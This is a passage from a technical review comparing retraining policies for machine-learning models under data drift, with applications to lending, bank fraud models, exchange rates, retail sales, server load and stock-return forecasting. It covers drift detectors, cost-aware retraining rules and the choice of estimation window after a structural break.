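For example, with δ = 0.002, ADWIN might split a window of 500 predictions into the 300 oldest and the 200 newest. Then h = 120, ln(4n/δ) = 13.8 and ε = √(13.8/240) = 0.24. If 72 of the older predictions are wrong (24%) and 90 of the newer ones are (45%), the gap of 21 points is below ε and ADWIN signals no change. If 100 of the newer predictions are wrong (50%), the gap is 26 points and ADWIN signals a change.

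Making the test less strict by raising δ 25-fold, to 0.05, only lowers ε from 0.24 to 0.21. A longer window, with 5,000 older errors and 1,000 newer ones, lowers ε far more, to 0.10.

On the fraud dataset, ADWIN used its entire retraining allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. Dasari attributes this to the rarity of fraud, which made up 3.5% of transactions. Rarity alone is an unlikely cause, because a stream with few errors varies less than one with many, and ADWIN's guarantee against excessive false alarms holds for both if the errors are independent. They would not be independent if fraud came in bursts. Market forecast errors also cluster, because volatility does, so the guarantee is just as doubtful for a model that forecasts returns.

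Error tests can detect concept shift, which input tests cannot, and they aren't triggered by harmless changes in the inputs. But they can only be run once outcomes are known. Like the tests on forecasts of the equity premium, they also can't distinguish a decayed model from a period that is harder to predict.

### Schedules against triggers in 3,933 runs

Dasari compared scheduled retraining, the error-threshold rule, ADWIN and never retraining. All four policies used the same logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the same data streams. Dasari limited retraining to 5, 10 or 20 times per stream, and the scheduled policy spread its retrains evenly. A new model took effect only after a delay of 11, 105 or 520 observations, during which no other retrain could start. Further runs used delays of 3 and 2,050 observations.

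The synthetic streams had 10,000 observations, and the relationship between inputs and outcome changed halfway through. The change was abrupt, gradual (spread over 1,000 observations) or recurring (switching back and forth every 1,000 observations). The real data were records of network traffic, some of it malicious, and about 1.35 million loans from the online lender LendingClub. Dasari built streams of 50,000 observations from each dataset and added the same three kinds of change.

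Every policy ran in two modes, one with the model frozen between retrains and one with incremental updates after each observation in addition to the retrains. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after the change.

| Data | Model between retrains | Scheduled | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Updated | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 77.4 |
| Network traffic | Updated | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 96.0 |
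| LendingClub | Updated | 70.2 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Synthetic, abrupt | Frozen | 70.3 | 61.8 | 61.4 | 48.9 |
| Synthetic, gradual | Frozen | 71.2 | 61.4 | 55.2 | 50.1 |
| Synthetic, recurring | Frozen | 56.0 | 60.1 | 57.8 | 52.5 |
| Network traffic | Frozen | 84.4 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 28.7 |
| LendingClub | Frozen | 70.4 | 66.7 | 69.2 | 48.9 |

When models were updated incrementally, the choice of retraining policy made little difference. Dasari counted a difference as practically significant if it exceeded two percentage points and half a standard deviation, and none of 54 comparisons met that standard. By the time a policy triggered a full retrain, the updates had already adapted the model. On LendingClub, scheduled retraining did slightly worse than no retraining, because each retrain replaced the incrementally updated model with one fitted to a small recent sample.

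With a frozen model, 44 of the 54 comparisons were practically significant. On the synthetic data, scheduled retraining beat both triggers by 8.6 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual change, and these gaps remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Under recurring change the triggers did better, by 4.1 points for the error threshold, but that lead was not significant (corrected p = 0.14). On LendingClub, scheduled retraining did best under all three kinds of change. On the network data, the reported averages imply that ADWIN and scheduled retraining performed about equally under recurring change and that the error threshold did worse. These results are therefore weak evidence for using triggers under recurring change.

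The error threshold failed mostly because of false alarms. It triggered 66–77% of its retrains before the change. With the shortest delay, it averaged 11.7 retrains before the change and none after. A longer delay helped because it blocked some of the false alarms. Under abrupt change, accuracy rose from 49.3% with the shortest of the three main delays to 71.7% with the longest.

ADWIN had the opposite problem. In a window of 500 observations, the smallest gap in error rate it can detect at δ = 0.002 is about 23.5 percentage points. The abrupt change raised the frozen model's error rate by roughly 27 points, only slightly above that threshold, so detection depended on chance, and in some streams ADWIN never signalled. Under gradual change, the two halves of the window differ by only about 7 points. Dasari concludes that ADWIN cannot detect gradual drift, but the window setting is partly responsible.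 Bifet and Gavaldà's design lets the window grow while the data look stable, and a window of several thousand observations would have made this change easy to detect.

Delay also caused the schedule to skip some retrains. With 20 retrains in 10,000 observations, one is due every 500, but the longest delay was 520. At that delay, every second retrain came due while the previous one was still in progress, so only about 10 took place. Keeping the delay shorter than the interval between retrains avoids this.

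Much of this result depends on the hard cap on retrains. A false alarm in the experiment permanently uses up a retrain that the model needs later, but a firm that retrains unnecessarily in March can usually retrain again in June. The result also depends on the choice of data. Dasari rejected three of five candidate real datasets, including the fraud data, because they did not show a learnable task with a shift that clearly hurt a frozen model. The results therefore apply to settings where harmful change is certain to come.

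Other features of the test limit how far the incremental result carries over. The model was linear, and a deep network can respond quite differently to continued training. Outcomes also arrived immediately after each prediction. The artificial changes were enormous by market standards. The frozen model was right only 28.7% of the time on a yes-or-no task, which is worse than a coin toss, so the relationship must have largely reversed. Incremental updates can learn a reversed relationship quickly because the errors are large and consistent. They would have far less information to learn from if a weak return signal faded to nothing.

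### When a new model takes weeks to deploy

Some model owners can't use incremental updates. BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, forbids feeding live data to its models without manual checks. The bank learns the correct label for a transaction after about 10 days, and a retrained model then spends 28 days in quality checks before use. The old model handles about 20,000 transactions during those 38 days.

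In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues measured the effect of this wait. The bank's real model was too sensitive to share, so they followed the bank's instructions to build a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that accepts or refuses transactions. The data covered 1,093,587 transactions over 5.6 years, and they trained the initial model on the first 400,000. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between predicted and actual labels. A difference of 0.01 in this score corresponds to about 3,000 transactions for the bank.

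Simonetto and colleagues compared seven fixed retraining schedules, from every 5,000 transactions to every 400,000, with 15 versions of drift detectors. Some detectors monitored the inputs, using statistical tests or measures of distance between distributions. Others monitored errors, including ADWIN, KSWIN (a KS test on recent errors) and HDDM (which applies a bound like ADWIN's to averages of the errors). Two more used the model's uncertainty or an estimate of its accuracy that needs no labels. They tuned the detectors on the training data, then recorded the score and number of retrains for each setting on the later data.

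The table counts the settings on the Pareto front, those for which no other setting scored higher with as few retrains. It covers the bank's data and a LendingClub dataset given the same delays.

| Method | Bank, no delay | Bank, delay | LendingClub, no delay | LendingClub, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Inputs: statistical tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs: distance between distributions | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
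| Inputs: main components (PCA-CD) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors: ADWIN | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Errors: HDDM, plain average | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors: HDDM, recent errors weighted more | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors: KSWIN | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Errors: Page–Hinkley (running total) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors: DDM and EDDM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model uncertainty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated accuracy (Aries) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

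Delay changed which detectors did best, and the change differed between the two datasets. HDDM gained most on the bank's data but never reached the front on LendingClub. Statistical tests on the inputs never reached the front on either dataset, which fits the fraud example.

With the delay, fixed schedules were the best choice for the bank if it retrained up to seven times. Between seven and 22 retrains, no method was clearly best. Above 22, error-based detectors needed fewer retrains for the same score, and one HDDM setting with 32 retrains beat the best schedule, which used 136. That comparison favours the detectors because it included at least 108 detector settings but only seven schedules, and the best of 108 settings will score well partly by luck.

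The differences in score were small. Delay lowered the best score from 0.5909 to 0.5871, or roughly 1,100 transactions on the bank's scale. Simonetto and colleagues report that ignoring delay overstates the benefit of detectors by up to 39.86%. This figure presumably refers to the gain over never retraining, since the score itself fell by less than 1%. Tuning the model's settings at the start mattered more than any retraining rule. In a separate comparison without delays, initial tuning raised the score from 0.5678 to 0.5887, while retraining every 20,000 transactions instead of every 400,000 added only 0.0045. Repeating the tuning at each retrain brought no further gain on the bank's data.

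Simonetto and colleagues then halved and doubled the 28-day deployment delay without retuning the detectors. Only fixed schedules, the distance measure and the weighted HDDM kept some settings on the bank's front under both delays. A bank that expects its approval times to vary has a reason to prefer a fixed schedule, because it has only one setting that could be wrong.

The third dataset is closer to a market, because the models predict every half hour whether an electricity price will rise or fall. With the 38-day delay, no schedule or detector beat the original model, even with a retrain every 10 days. With a total delay of 10 days, error-based detectors did best with 12 or more retrains, but never retraining was still best with fewer. A plausible reason is that the relationship between the inputs and the price changed faster than new models could be deployed, so each replacement was already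 out of date. A trading firm that can deploy overnight avoids most of this problem.

### What supervisors ask before a changed model goes live

Part of the wait comes from the checks that supervisors expect of banks. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. Under it, validation generally takes place before a model's first use. For later changes, the timing and depth of validation can depend on how often and how much the model changes. A bank that urgently needs a model before validation is complete should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance is not enforceable and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

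British expectations are more specific about model changes. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) asks firms to define what counts as a material change and to set procedures for validating, independently reviewing and approving such changes. Testing should compare the model's output before and after the change with actual outcomes. The same applies to models that recalibrate themselves, if their small changes add up to a material one over time. The principles apply to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Hedge funds have no such obligation, but comparing the old and new models on the same outcomes is sensible for anyone.

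### One refit in nine years of loans

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, judged triggers more favourably. They trained boosted decision trees on LendingClub loans made before 2010, then predicted defaults for each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. They added no artificial changes, so any shift in the data was real.

The study compared four policies. One never changed the model. Another recalibrated it every year, which adjusts the predicted probabilities but leaves the ranking of borrowers essentially unchanged. A rolling policy refitted the model every year on the previous three years of data. The triggered policy measured how far the inputs had shifted by averaging KS statistics for numerical inputs and a similar distance for categorical ones. It did nothing if the shift was below a lower limit, recalibrated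 if the shift was between the lower and upper limits and the probabilities had become inaccurate, and retrained if the shift was above the upper limit.

| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate yearly | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Refit yearly | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

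AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Volatility is the average yearly change in these two measures combined. In the cost column, a retrain is assumed to cost five times as much as a recalibration.

The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years. It achieved 62% of the rolling policy's gain in AUC at 27% of the cost, a worthwhile trade-off if each refit requires weeks of validation. But the original model had little data to learn from, because LendingClub had made only a few thousand loans by the end of 2009. A single refit on a much larger sample would have helped even if borrowers had not changed.

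The triggered policy also had the lowest volatility, which Rahman and Tabassum emphasize, but this is weak evidence in its favour. They tried 69 pairs of limits on the same nine years and chose the pair with the lowest volatility within a cost limit, so its volatility was bound to look low. Even so, the triggered policy's 95% interval (0.026 to 0.069) almost coincides with the rolling policy's (0.028 to 0.066). Low volatility is also a questionable goal, because improvements raise volatility and a consistently useless model would score perfectly.

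The trigger's design is also a weakness, because it checks the inputs first and so does not respond to a pure concept shift, however large the errors become. A market model's inputs may look normal while a signal disappears, so its trigger should check the errors before the inputs.

Recalibration is worth copying, though, because it takes far less data than a refit and may be enough when a signal has weakened but not vanished. The regression of returns on a frozen network's forecasts, which tests for decay, can also be used to rescale those forecasts.

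### Default labels and market returns

All of these experiments assume that loan outcomes are known sooner than they are in practice. Rahman and Tabassum note that defaults typically become visible 6 to 12 months after a loan is made, but they treat each year's outcomes as complete. LendingClub's loans ran for three or five years, so a lender retraining in January 2013 could not have known how most of its 2012 loans would end, yet the yearly refits used this information. A lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

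Labels are much easier to get for returns than for loans. The label for a one-day forecast arrives the next day, and the model's owner observes the return on every stock, including those with unfavorable forecasts. Longer horizons still involve some delay. A model that predicts 20-day returns can't train on the latest 20 days, which may be the first days after a change.

The noise in returns is a far greater obstacle. Suppose a model predicts the direction of a daily return correctly 52% of the time and then decays to 50%. With δ = 0.002, ADWIN needs about 48,000 forecasts on each side of the change before a two-point gap reaches its detection threshold. For a single asset, that is about 190 years. A one-sided 5% test given the old accuracy rate and the date of the change would still need about 3,900 forecasts, or 15 years, for an 80% chance of detection. With 1,000 stocks, ADWIN would need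 48 days on each side if the errors were independent, but they aren't. One bad day for the whole market can produce hundreds of errors at once, and a detector that treats them as independent will falsely signal a change.

Retraining may also help less in markets than in lending after a real change. When a lender loosens its standards or a recession hits, default still depends on income and debt, though perhaps in different proportions, and a new model can learn the new proportions. But if traders have traded on a price pattern until it disappeared, recent data may contain no new pattern to replace it. Dasari's experiment found large gains from retraining on data streams where each change replaced the old relationship with an equally strong new one.

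## Retraining rules for neural forecasters: exchange rates, retail sales and server load

A drift detector signals that something has changed, but not whether a new model would be enough of an improvement to justify the cost of training it. Three newer rules are meant to address this. CARA compares the harm from keeping an old model with the cost of a new one, UPF forecasts how well the old and new models would perform, and PILOT learns to predict when a model's error is about to rise. The test of PILOT compared all three on daily exchange rates, one of the few direct comparisons of retraining rules on market data.

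### CARA: staleness against cost

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a property firm that uses a model to predict house prices. If the prices of studio flats change but the firm's customers ask only about mansions, a new model would hardly help. CARA (Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm) therefore gives most weight to errors on examples that resemble the cases the model now has to predict, which are called queries. For a query q and a dataset D, it computes

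ψ(q, D) = average over the examples (x, y) in D of [similarity(q, x) × loss(x, y)].

The staleness cost is the increase in this figure since training:

staleness = sum over current queries of [ψ(q, new data) − ψ(q, training data)].

The subtraction allows for queries that were always hard to predict.

The owner states the retraining cost, κ, in the same units as staleness. If staleness counts wrong predictions and the owner would accept 150 of them to avoid a retrain, κ is 150. A stale model usually stays stale, so 30 wrong predictions per period can justify a retrain well before any single period has 150. CARA therefore retrains when staleness reaches a threshold τ, instead of using the simplest rule, which is to retrain when it reaches κ. It sets τ to the value that would have given the lowest total cost on past data. One variant adds up staleness since the last retrain, and another picks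 the best fixed interval between retrains.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested CARA with random forests on yes-or-no predictions, including whether an Australian electricity price would rise or fall. On the electricity data, CARA's total cost averaged 8% above that of the best schedule in hindsight, compared with 11% for the simple rule, 17% for never retraining and 286% for ADWIN, the adaptive-window detector from the loan experiments. This comparison favors CARA because the cost is calculated using CARA's own estimate of staleness. ADWIN's predictions were more accurate (72% correct against 68%), but it retrained 20 times, compared with an average of 2.4 times for CARA.

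Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, object that CARA assumes the task's difficulty never changes. This is a serious problem for forecasting returns, because CARA would count a rise in volatility as staleness even if no new model could do better. As with the breakdown test, anyone using a neural network should also replace the training data in the formula with held-out data from the same period.

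### UPF: forecasting the performance of both models

Regol and colleagues' own rule, UPF (Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster), minimises

total cost = α × (number of retrains) + sum over periods of the error rate of the model in use.

Here α is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. To use this formula, the owner needs error rates for future periods, including those of models that haven't been trained yet.

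UPF estimates them from the record of earlier models. Each past model has an error rate in each later period, and a linear regression predicts that rate from the date of training, the date of use, the gap between them and a measure of how far the data have shifted. UPF then puts a probability distribution around each prediction and works out the range of total costs for retraining now and for keeping the old model. It retrains if

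Q₉₅(total cost if retrained) < Q₉₅(total cost if kept),

where Q₉₅ is the level that the cost has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

Comparing high quantiles of cost penalises uncertainty. Suppose keeping the old model has an expected cost of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and retraining has an expected cost of 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If both costs are normally distributed, their 95th percentiles are 2.16 and 2.23, so UPF keeps the old model even though retraining has the lower expected cost.

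UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven classification datasets, and CARA narrowly beat it on the flight-delay dataset. On the electricity data with a low retraining cost (α = 0.1), UPF lost accuracy by retraining too rarely. It retrained 2.5 times on average and was right 75% of the time, while the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times and was right 83% of the time.

A fund could keep the same record by scoring each year's model on every later year, but it would have few past models to learn from. It would also do better to forecast the models' information coefficients than their squared errors, because squared errors again depend mostly on volatility.

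### PILOT: predicting a rise in error

Kwak, Jung and Park proposed PILOT in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*. It uses nothing except the model's past forecast errors. Nobody can observe whether a retrain would have helped on a given day, so PILOT trains on a substitute, called a pseudo-label, which measures whether the error rose. It works as follows:

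1. Freeze the trained forecaster and run it on a later stretch of data.
2. For each time t in that stretch, compute the pseudo-label g(t) = (average squared error over the next 48 hours) − (average squared error over the previous 48 hours).
3. Summarise the errors known at time t in 15 numbers. These are the average, the maximum and the latest value of five error measures over the last 24 steps.
4. Train a small neural network to predict g(t) from those 15 numbers. Its output is the score s(t).
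5. In live use, subtract the running mean of the scores from each new score and divide by their running standard deviation. Retrain if the result exceeds 1, provided that at least 50 scores are available and that 100 hours (the cooldown) have passed since the last retrain.

Each retrain is an incremental update on the latest 1,000 observations.

The threshold is relative to past scores. If the scores were stable and normally distributed, about 16% of them would exceed it, so PILOT would keep retraining even in a market that never changed. The cooldown limits how often this happens.

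The pseudo-label also fails to distinguish a burst of volatility from a decaying model. Kwak and colleagues tried labels that measure the real benefit of a retrain by simulating one at each past date and comparing later errors. Compared with the pseudo-label, these labels gave slightly higher average error with two of the three forecasters and about the same or slightly lower error with the third. On these datasets, at least, the pseudo-label took less computation and lost little accuracy.

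### PILOT against six alternatives

Kwak and colleagues compared PILOT with never retraining, a fixed schedule, ADWIN, KSWIN (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on recent errors), CARA and UPF. The eight datasets cover electricity use, road traffic, weather, exchange rates and four sets of readings from electrical transformers. They applied each policy to three forecasters: DLinear, a linear model; iTransformer, which uses the transformer architecture behind language models; and TimesNet, a convolutional network. All three forecast the next 96 steps from the previous 96.

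PILOT had the best average rank with every forecaster, but with TimesNet it only narrowly beat the fixed schedule (2.92 against 3.00). Its error was significantly lower at the 5% level in 14 of 18 comparisons with an alternative. The four exceptions were all with TimesNet, against the fixed schedule, ADWIN, KSWIN and UPF.

These significance tests overstate the evidence. Each used 24 pairs of results, from eight datasets and three random seeds, but three runs on the same data are far from independent. With eight independent pairs, the smallest possible p-value for this test is 0.004, but Kwak and colleagues report several below 0.001.

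They also tried to separate the effect of when PILOT retrains from how often it does. For DLinear, they compared PILOT with an evenly spaced schedule that had the same number of retrains, and PILOT did better on seven of the eight datasets. But on one transformer dataset, the evenly spaced schedule had an error of 0.562 with about 17 retrains, while the fixed schedule in the main comparison had an error of 0.451 with 16. Schedules this similar should not produce errors that differ by about a quarter. Either the results depend heavily on the exact retraining dates, or the two experiments differed in something besides timing. Either way, the comparison is weak evidence that PILOT chooses good times to retrain.

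### Exchange rates and the no-change forecast

The exchange-rate dataset contains daily values of eight currencies. The table gives the mean squared error on standardised rates, with the average number of retrains in brackets.

| Policy | DLinear | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.0888 | 0.0939 | 0.1828 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.0785 (7) | 0.1000 (7) | 0.1680 (7) |
| ADWIN | 0.0844 (1) | 0.0923 (2) | 0.1702 (4.3) |
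| KSWIN | 0.0785 (13) | 0.1085 (13) | 0.1656 (13) |
| CARA | 0.0782 (4) | 0.1039 (8.3) | 0.1659 (5) |
| UPF | 0.0888 (0) | 0.0939 (1) | 0.1828 (0) |
| PILOT | 0.0776 (23) | 0.1125 (20.7) | 0.1659 (9) |

With DLinear, seven scheduled retrains cut the error by 12%. PILOT's 23 retrains cut it by 13%, and CARA's four cut it by almost as much. The gap of 0.0006 between PILOT and CARA equals the standard deviation of PILOT's results across seeds. If each retrain needed a day of checks, CARA or the schedule would be the better choice.

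With iTransformer, PILOT was the worst policy, with an error 20% higher than with no retraining. Only ADWIN, which retrained twice, improved on the original model. Since the currencies and dates were the same, the harm came from how this network responded to the updates. A rule chosen for one network therefore may not suit another.

PILOT also had little recent information here. On daily data, its 48-hour windows contain only two steps, and a 96-day forecast can't be scored until all 96 days have passed. The newest error PILOT could use therefore came from a forecast made more than four months earlier.

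A more basic check is to compare these errors with that of a forecast that repeats the last known rate. Zeng, Chen and colleagues report an error of 0.081 for this forecast on the same benchmark and 96-day horizon in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022). DLinear did worse than this without retraining, and iTransformer and TimesNet did worse under every policy. TimesNet's lowest error was about twice that of repeating the last rate.

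A forecast of no change in a rate is a forecast of zero return, so these errors can be converted to an out-of-sample R² with zero as the benchmark. DLinear's R² is −0.10 without retraining, 0.03 with the schedule and 0.04 with PILOT. Most of the gain from retraining therefore came from bringing DLinear up to the accuracy of a no-change forecast. A plausible explanation is that DLinear had learned to expect rates near their old levels, and retraining on recent data corrected this. PILOT's remaining 4% reduction in squared error relative to the no-change forecast could easily be luck, because the test covers about 1,500 trading days, or some 15 separate 96-day periods, and the currencies partly move together.

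Exchange-rate models often fail to beat a no-change forecast, which uses the last value as the prediction. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that this forecast is the best possible if the series is a random walk, meaning that each change is pure noise. In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026), machine-learning models reached an R² of 0.84 to 0.92 on the level of the US–Canadian dollar rate, yet the no-change forecast beat them at every horizon. More complex networks don't necessarily help. *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (2026) found that a transformer did worse than a simple linear model on euro–dollar rates sampled every 30 seconds, and that making the transformer larger widened the gap.

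A comparison of retraining rules on market data should therefore always include the no-change forecast. DLinear's results look like successful adaptation to a changing market if that baseline is left out, but compared with it, they are weak evidence that any of these rules produced forecasts a trader could use.

### Retail sales: from weekly retraining to none

Retail sales are far more predictable, and the timing of retraining matters little for them. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten "global" models on two retail datasets. Each model learns from all the series in a dataset at once. Five were neural networks, four were methods based on decision trees, and one was a linear regression. The M5 dataset has 28,298 series of daily product sales at Walmart stores, and VN1 has 15,053 series of weekly sales, mostly from online sellers.

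Each model forecast a full year. Zanotti fully retrained it on an expanding window at one of ten fixed intervals, from every week to never within the year, and kept its other settings the same.

On the Walmart data, the accuracy of the sales forecasts hardly depended on the retraining interval, and on the weekly data, less frequent retraining often improved it. Even with no retraining all year, most models' errors rose by less than 5%. Zanotti also scored the models' estimates of uncertainty, which matter to a shop deciding how much spare stock to hold. On the Walmart data, these got steadily worse with longer intervals, though by no more than about 6%. On the weekly data, they were best with retraining roughly every four weeks.

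Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by 75%. For a retailer of Walmart's size, Zanotti estimates that forecasting with daily data would cost about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 without retraining. On the daily data, the neural networks saved less computing time than the other models, levelling off at about half.

Zanotti's follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), measures how much a forecast for a given date changes from one day or week to the next. Retraining less often made the forecasts steadier, with little or no loss of accuracy. Steadier forecasts would also be useful to a trading firm, because every revision can cause trades. The paper also tested two classical methods that fit a separate model to each series, and these lost accuracy as the retraining interval grew. A model that learns from many series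 at once seems to need retraining less often.

A network that forecasts a thousand stocks is also a global model, so this finding may partly carry over. But Zanotti attributes the results to stable demand and leaves financial series for future work. The follow-up includes 2,557 daily series from the M4 competition, some of them financial, but gives no separate result for those. Sales models also take recent sales as inputs, so if a product becomes popular, the forecast rises without retraining. Recent returns are much less useful for predicting future returns, so a return forecaster can't rely on its inputs in this way.

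### Server load: half as many retrains

Zanotti tested only fixed intervals. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) compared retraining monthly with retraining when a drift detector signalled a change, at the Dutch bank ING. The bank forecasts the processor and memory use of its servers two weeks ahead, using separate boosted decision trees for each series. The test covered 16 series from eight machines over about nine months.

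The detector, FEDD, monitors the series itself rather than forecast errors. It computes features such as variance and autocorrelation for an eight-week reference window and for the latest two weeks, then measures the distance between the two sets of features. If a moving average of this distance changes enough, FEDD signals drift, and the bank's team retrains the model on all available data at the end of that week.

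FEDD led to 50–67% fewer retrains than the schedule, which is consistent with only about six or seven scheduled retrains per series and two or three with FEDD. Its forecasts were more accurate on seven series, equally accurate on one and less accurate on eight, and its average error was less than 1% higher. For many of the series, a model that was never retrained also stayed fairly accurate, so there was little decay for either policy to correct.

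The clear exception was one server, Machine 3, where FEDD's error was 5.7% higher than the monthly schedule's for processor use and 19.2% higher for memory. The server's load changed suddenly and often, for short periods. After each signal, FEDD stops monitoring until it has enough data for a new reference window, and it missed a large change during one of these pauses. The retrain after its first signal also came too early to include much of the new pattern. Monthly retraining avoided both problems because it continued regardless of the detector.

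PILOT's cooldown creates a similar blind spot, and markets can change as Machine 3 did, with a sudden crisis followed soon after by a partial recovery. Combining a trigger with a maximum time between retrains would limit the damage. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues instead suggest keeping series with short, sudden changes on a schedule and using the detector only for the others.

### How few retrains are enough if nothing changes

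In *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates*, Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved how rarely a model needs retraining when the only benefit is more data. Their main result assumes that examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that some version of the model could predict every outcome perfectly. It also assumes that the learning curve L(t), the expected error of a model trained on t examples, never rises.

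If the owner retrains each time the number of examples doubles, T examples require about log₂ T retrains. The total expected error is then at most twice that of retraining after every example.

The proof compares each stretch between retrainings with the stretch before it. Between examples 4 and 8, the owner uses a model trained on four examples. Its expected error is no higher than that of any model a constant retrainer used between examples 2 and 4. The later stretch is twice as long, so its total expected error is at most twice as large. The same bound holds for every stretch, and summing the bounds gives the result.

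With one example per trading day, 2,048 days (about eight years) would need 11 retrains, the last on day 1,024. If L(t) falls more slowly, as 1/t^a with a between 0 and 1, even fewer are enough, on the order of log log T. Sima and colleagues tried such a schedule on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Their formula allows only three retrains for that many images, and the model made three to four times as many errors as one updated after every image.

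The assumption of perfect predictability excludes returns, and a guarantee that total error stays within a factor of two would be useless for them. If the best possible model has a monthly R² of 1%, a forecast of zero has only about 1% more squared error. However, the proof requires only that the error curve never rises, so the same argument applies to avoidable error, the excess over the best possible model. In an unchanging market, a fund with 20 years of data could wait another 20 years before refitting and still meet the factor-of-two bound on avoidable error.

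Drift violates the premise because old examples no longer describe the outcomes the model has to predict. The model's error can then rise with time, and doubling the gaps between retrains puts the longest waits at the end, when the model is most out of date. For abrupt changes, Sima and colleagues give an algorithm that monitors losses, restarts the schedule when it detects a change and trains only on later data. The number of retrains it needs grows with the number of changes, so if changes arrive at a steady rate, the number of retrains grows in proportion to T instead of log T.

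Gradual drift has a similar effect. Let γ be the most that the distribution can change in one step, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event. Sima and colleagues show that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, about T × γ^(1/3) retrains over T steps are enough to match the best known guarantee for retraining at every step. The average interval between retrains is therefore constant for a given γ, and it doubles if the drift is eight times slower.

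These results for changing data assume that a model can again predict perfectly or almost perfectly once it has learned the new relationship. That makes a rise in losses easy to notice, whereas a return forecaster's losses are mostly noise before and after a change. Even in the noiseless setting, Sima and colleagues prove that no rule based only on observed losses can come close to the best schedule in every environment. To do so, the owner needs some prior knowledge of how quickly the model learns as well.

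## How much history to refit on: 17 US industry portfolios

The restart rule of Sima and colleagues discards all data from before a detected change. But returns are so noisy that discarding the old data can do more harm than the change did.

### When data from before a break still help

Suppose an owner wants to estimate a portfolio's average monthly return, and the true average changed by d at a known date. There are m months of data from before the break and n from after it, and monthly returns have a standard deviation of s. If the owner averages all the months, the expected squared error of the estimate is

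(m/(m + n))² × d² + s²/(m + n).

The first term is the bias from the old months and the second is noise. Using only the later months removes the bias but leaves noise of s²/n.

If s = 5%, with 12 months since the break and 48 before it, discarding the old months gives an error of 25/12 = 2.08, whatever the size of the break. Keeping them gives 0.58 if the average moved by 0.5% a month and 2.98 if it moved by 2%. The two errors are equal when d = s × √(1/m + 1/n), which is 1.6% a month here. That is exactly one standard error of the difference between the two averages, and a test at the 5% level would detect a break of that size only about 17% of the time. So a true break justifies dropping old data only if it is large relative to the noise in the new data.

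*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) finds that, for regressions with one break, the best window includes more old data when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since, and when volatility rose at the break. The last condition is easy to get backwards because a crisis seems like a reason to discard old data. Even with the 2% break, if volatility doubles to 10% afterward, the error is 8.33 when the old months are discarded and 3.23 when they are kept.

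The owner can also keep only some of the old months. With constant volatility, their formula for the best share of old data in the window is s²/(2nd²). For the 2% break this is 26% of the window, or about four of the 48 old months, and the error falls to 1.81. For any break below about 1% a month the formula exceeds 100%, so the owner should use all the old data.

### Choosing a window without knowing the break

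In practice nobody knows d, and the date of the break is uncertain too. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 observations to see which methods still work under these conditions. The table gives each method's squared forecast error relative to using all the data, for a break halfway through the series. One coefficient rises from 1 to 1.5 in the small break and from 1 to 2 in the large one. In the last column, only the standard deviation of the noise changes, from 1 to 4.

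| Method | No break | Small break | Large break | Noise rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data after the estimated break only | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| Best share of old data, from estimates | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Window that forecast best recently | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Average over all windows | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 1.04 |

The formula for the best share did no better than dropping the old data, because its inputs are poor estimates. The two methods that don't estimate the break's date did best when the break was small. Dropping the old data worked well when the break was large and a test could find it. However, these series were far more predictable than returns, and a break that is small here would be very large in a return regression.

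Averaging over windows means fitting the same model to several spans of history, all ending today, and taking the mean of the forecasts. The latest months are in every window, so they carry the most weight. Here is the earlier example again, with windows of 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 months.

| Data used | Error, 0.5% break | Error, 2% break |
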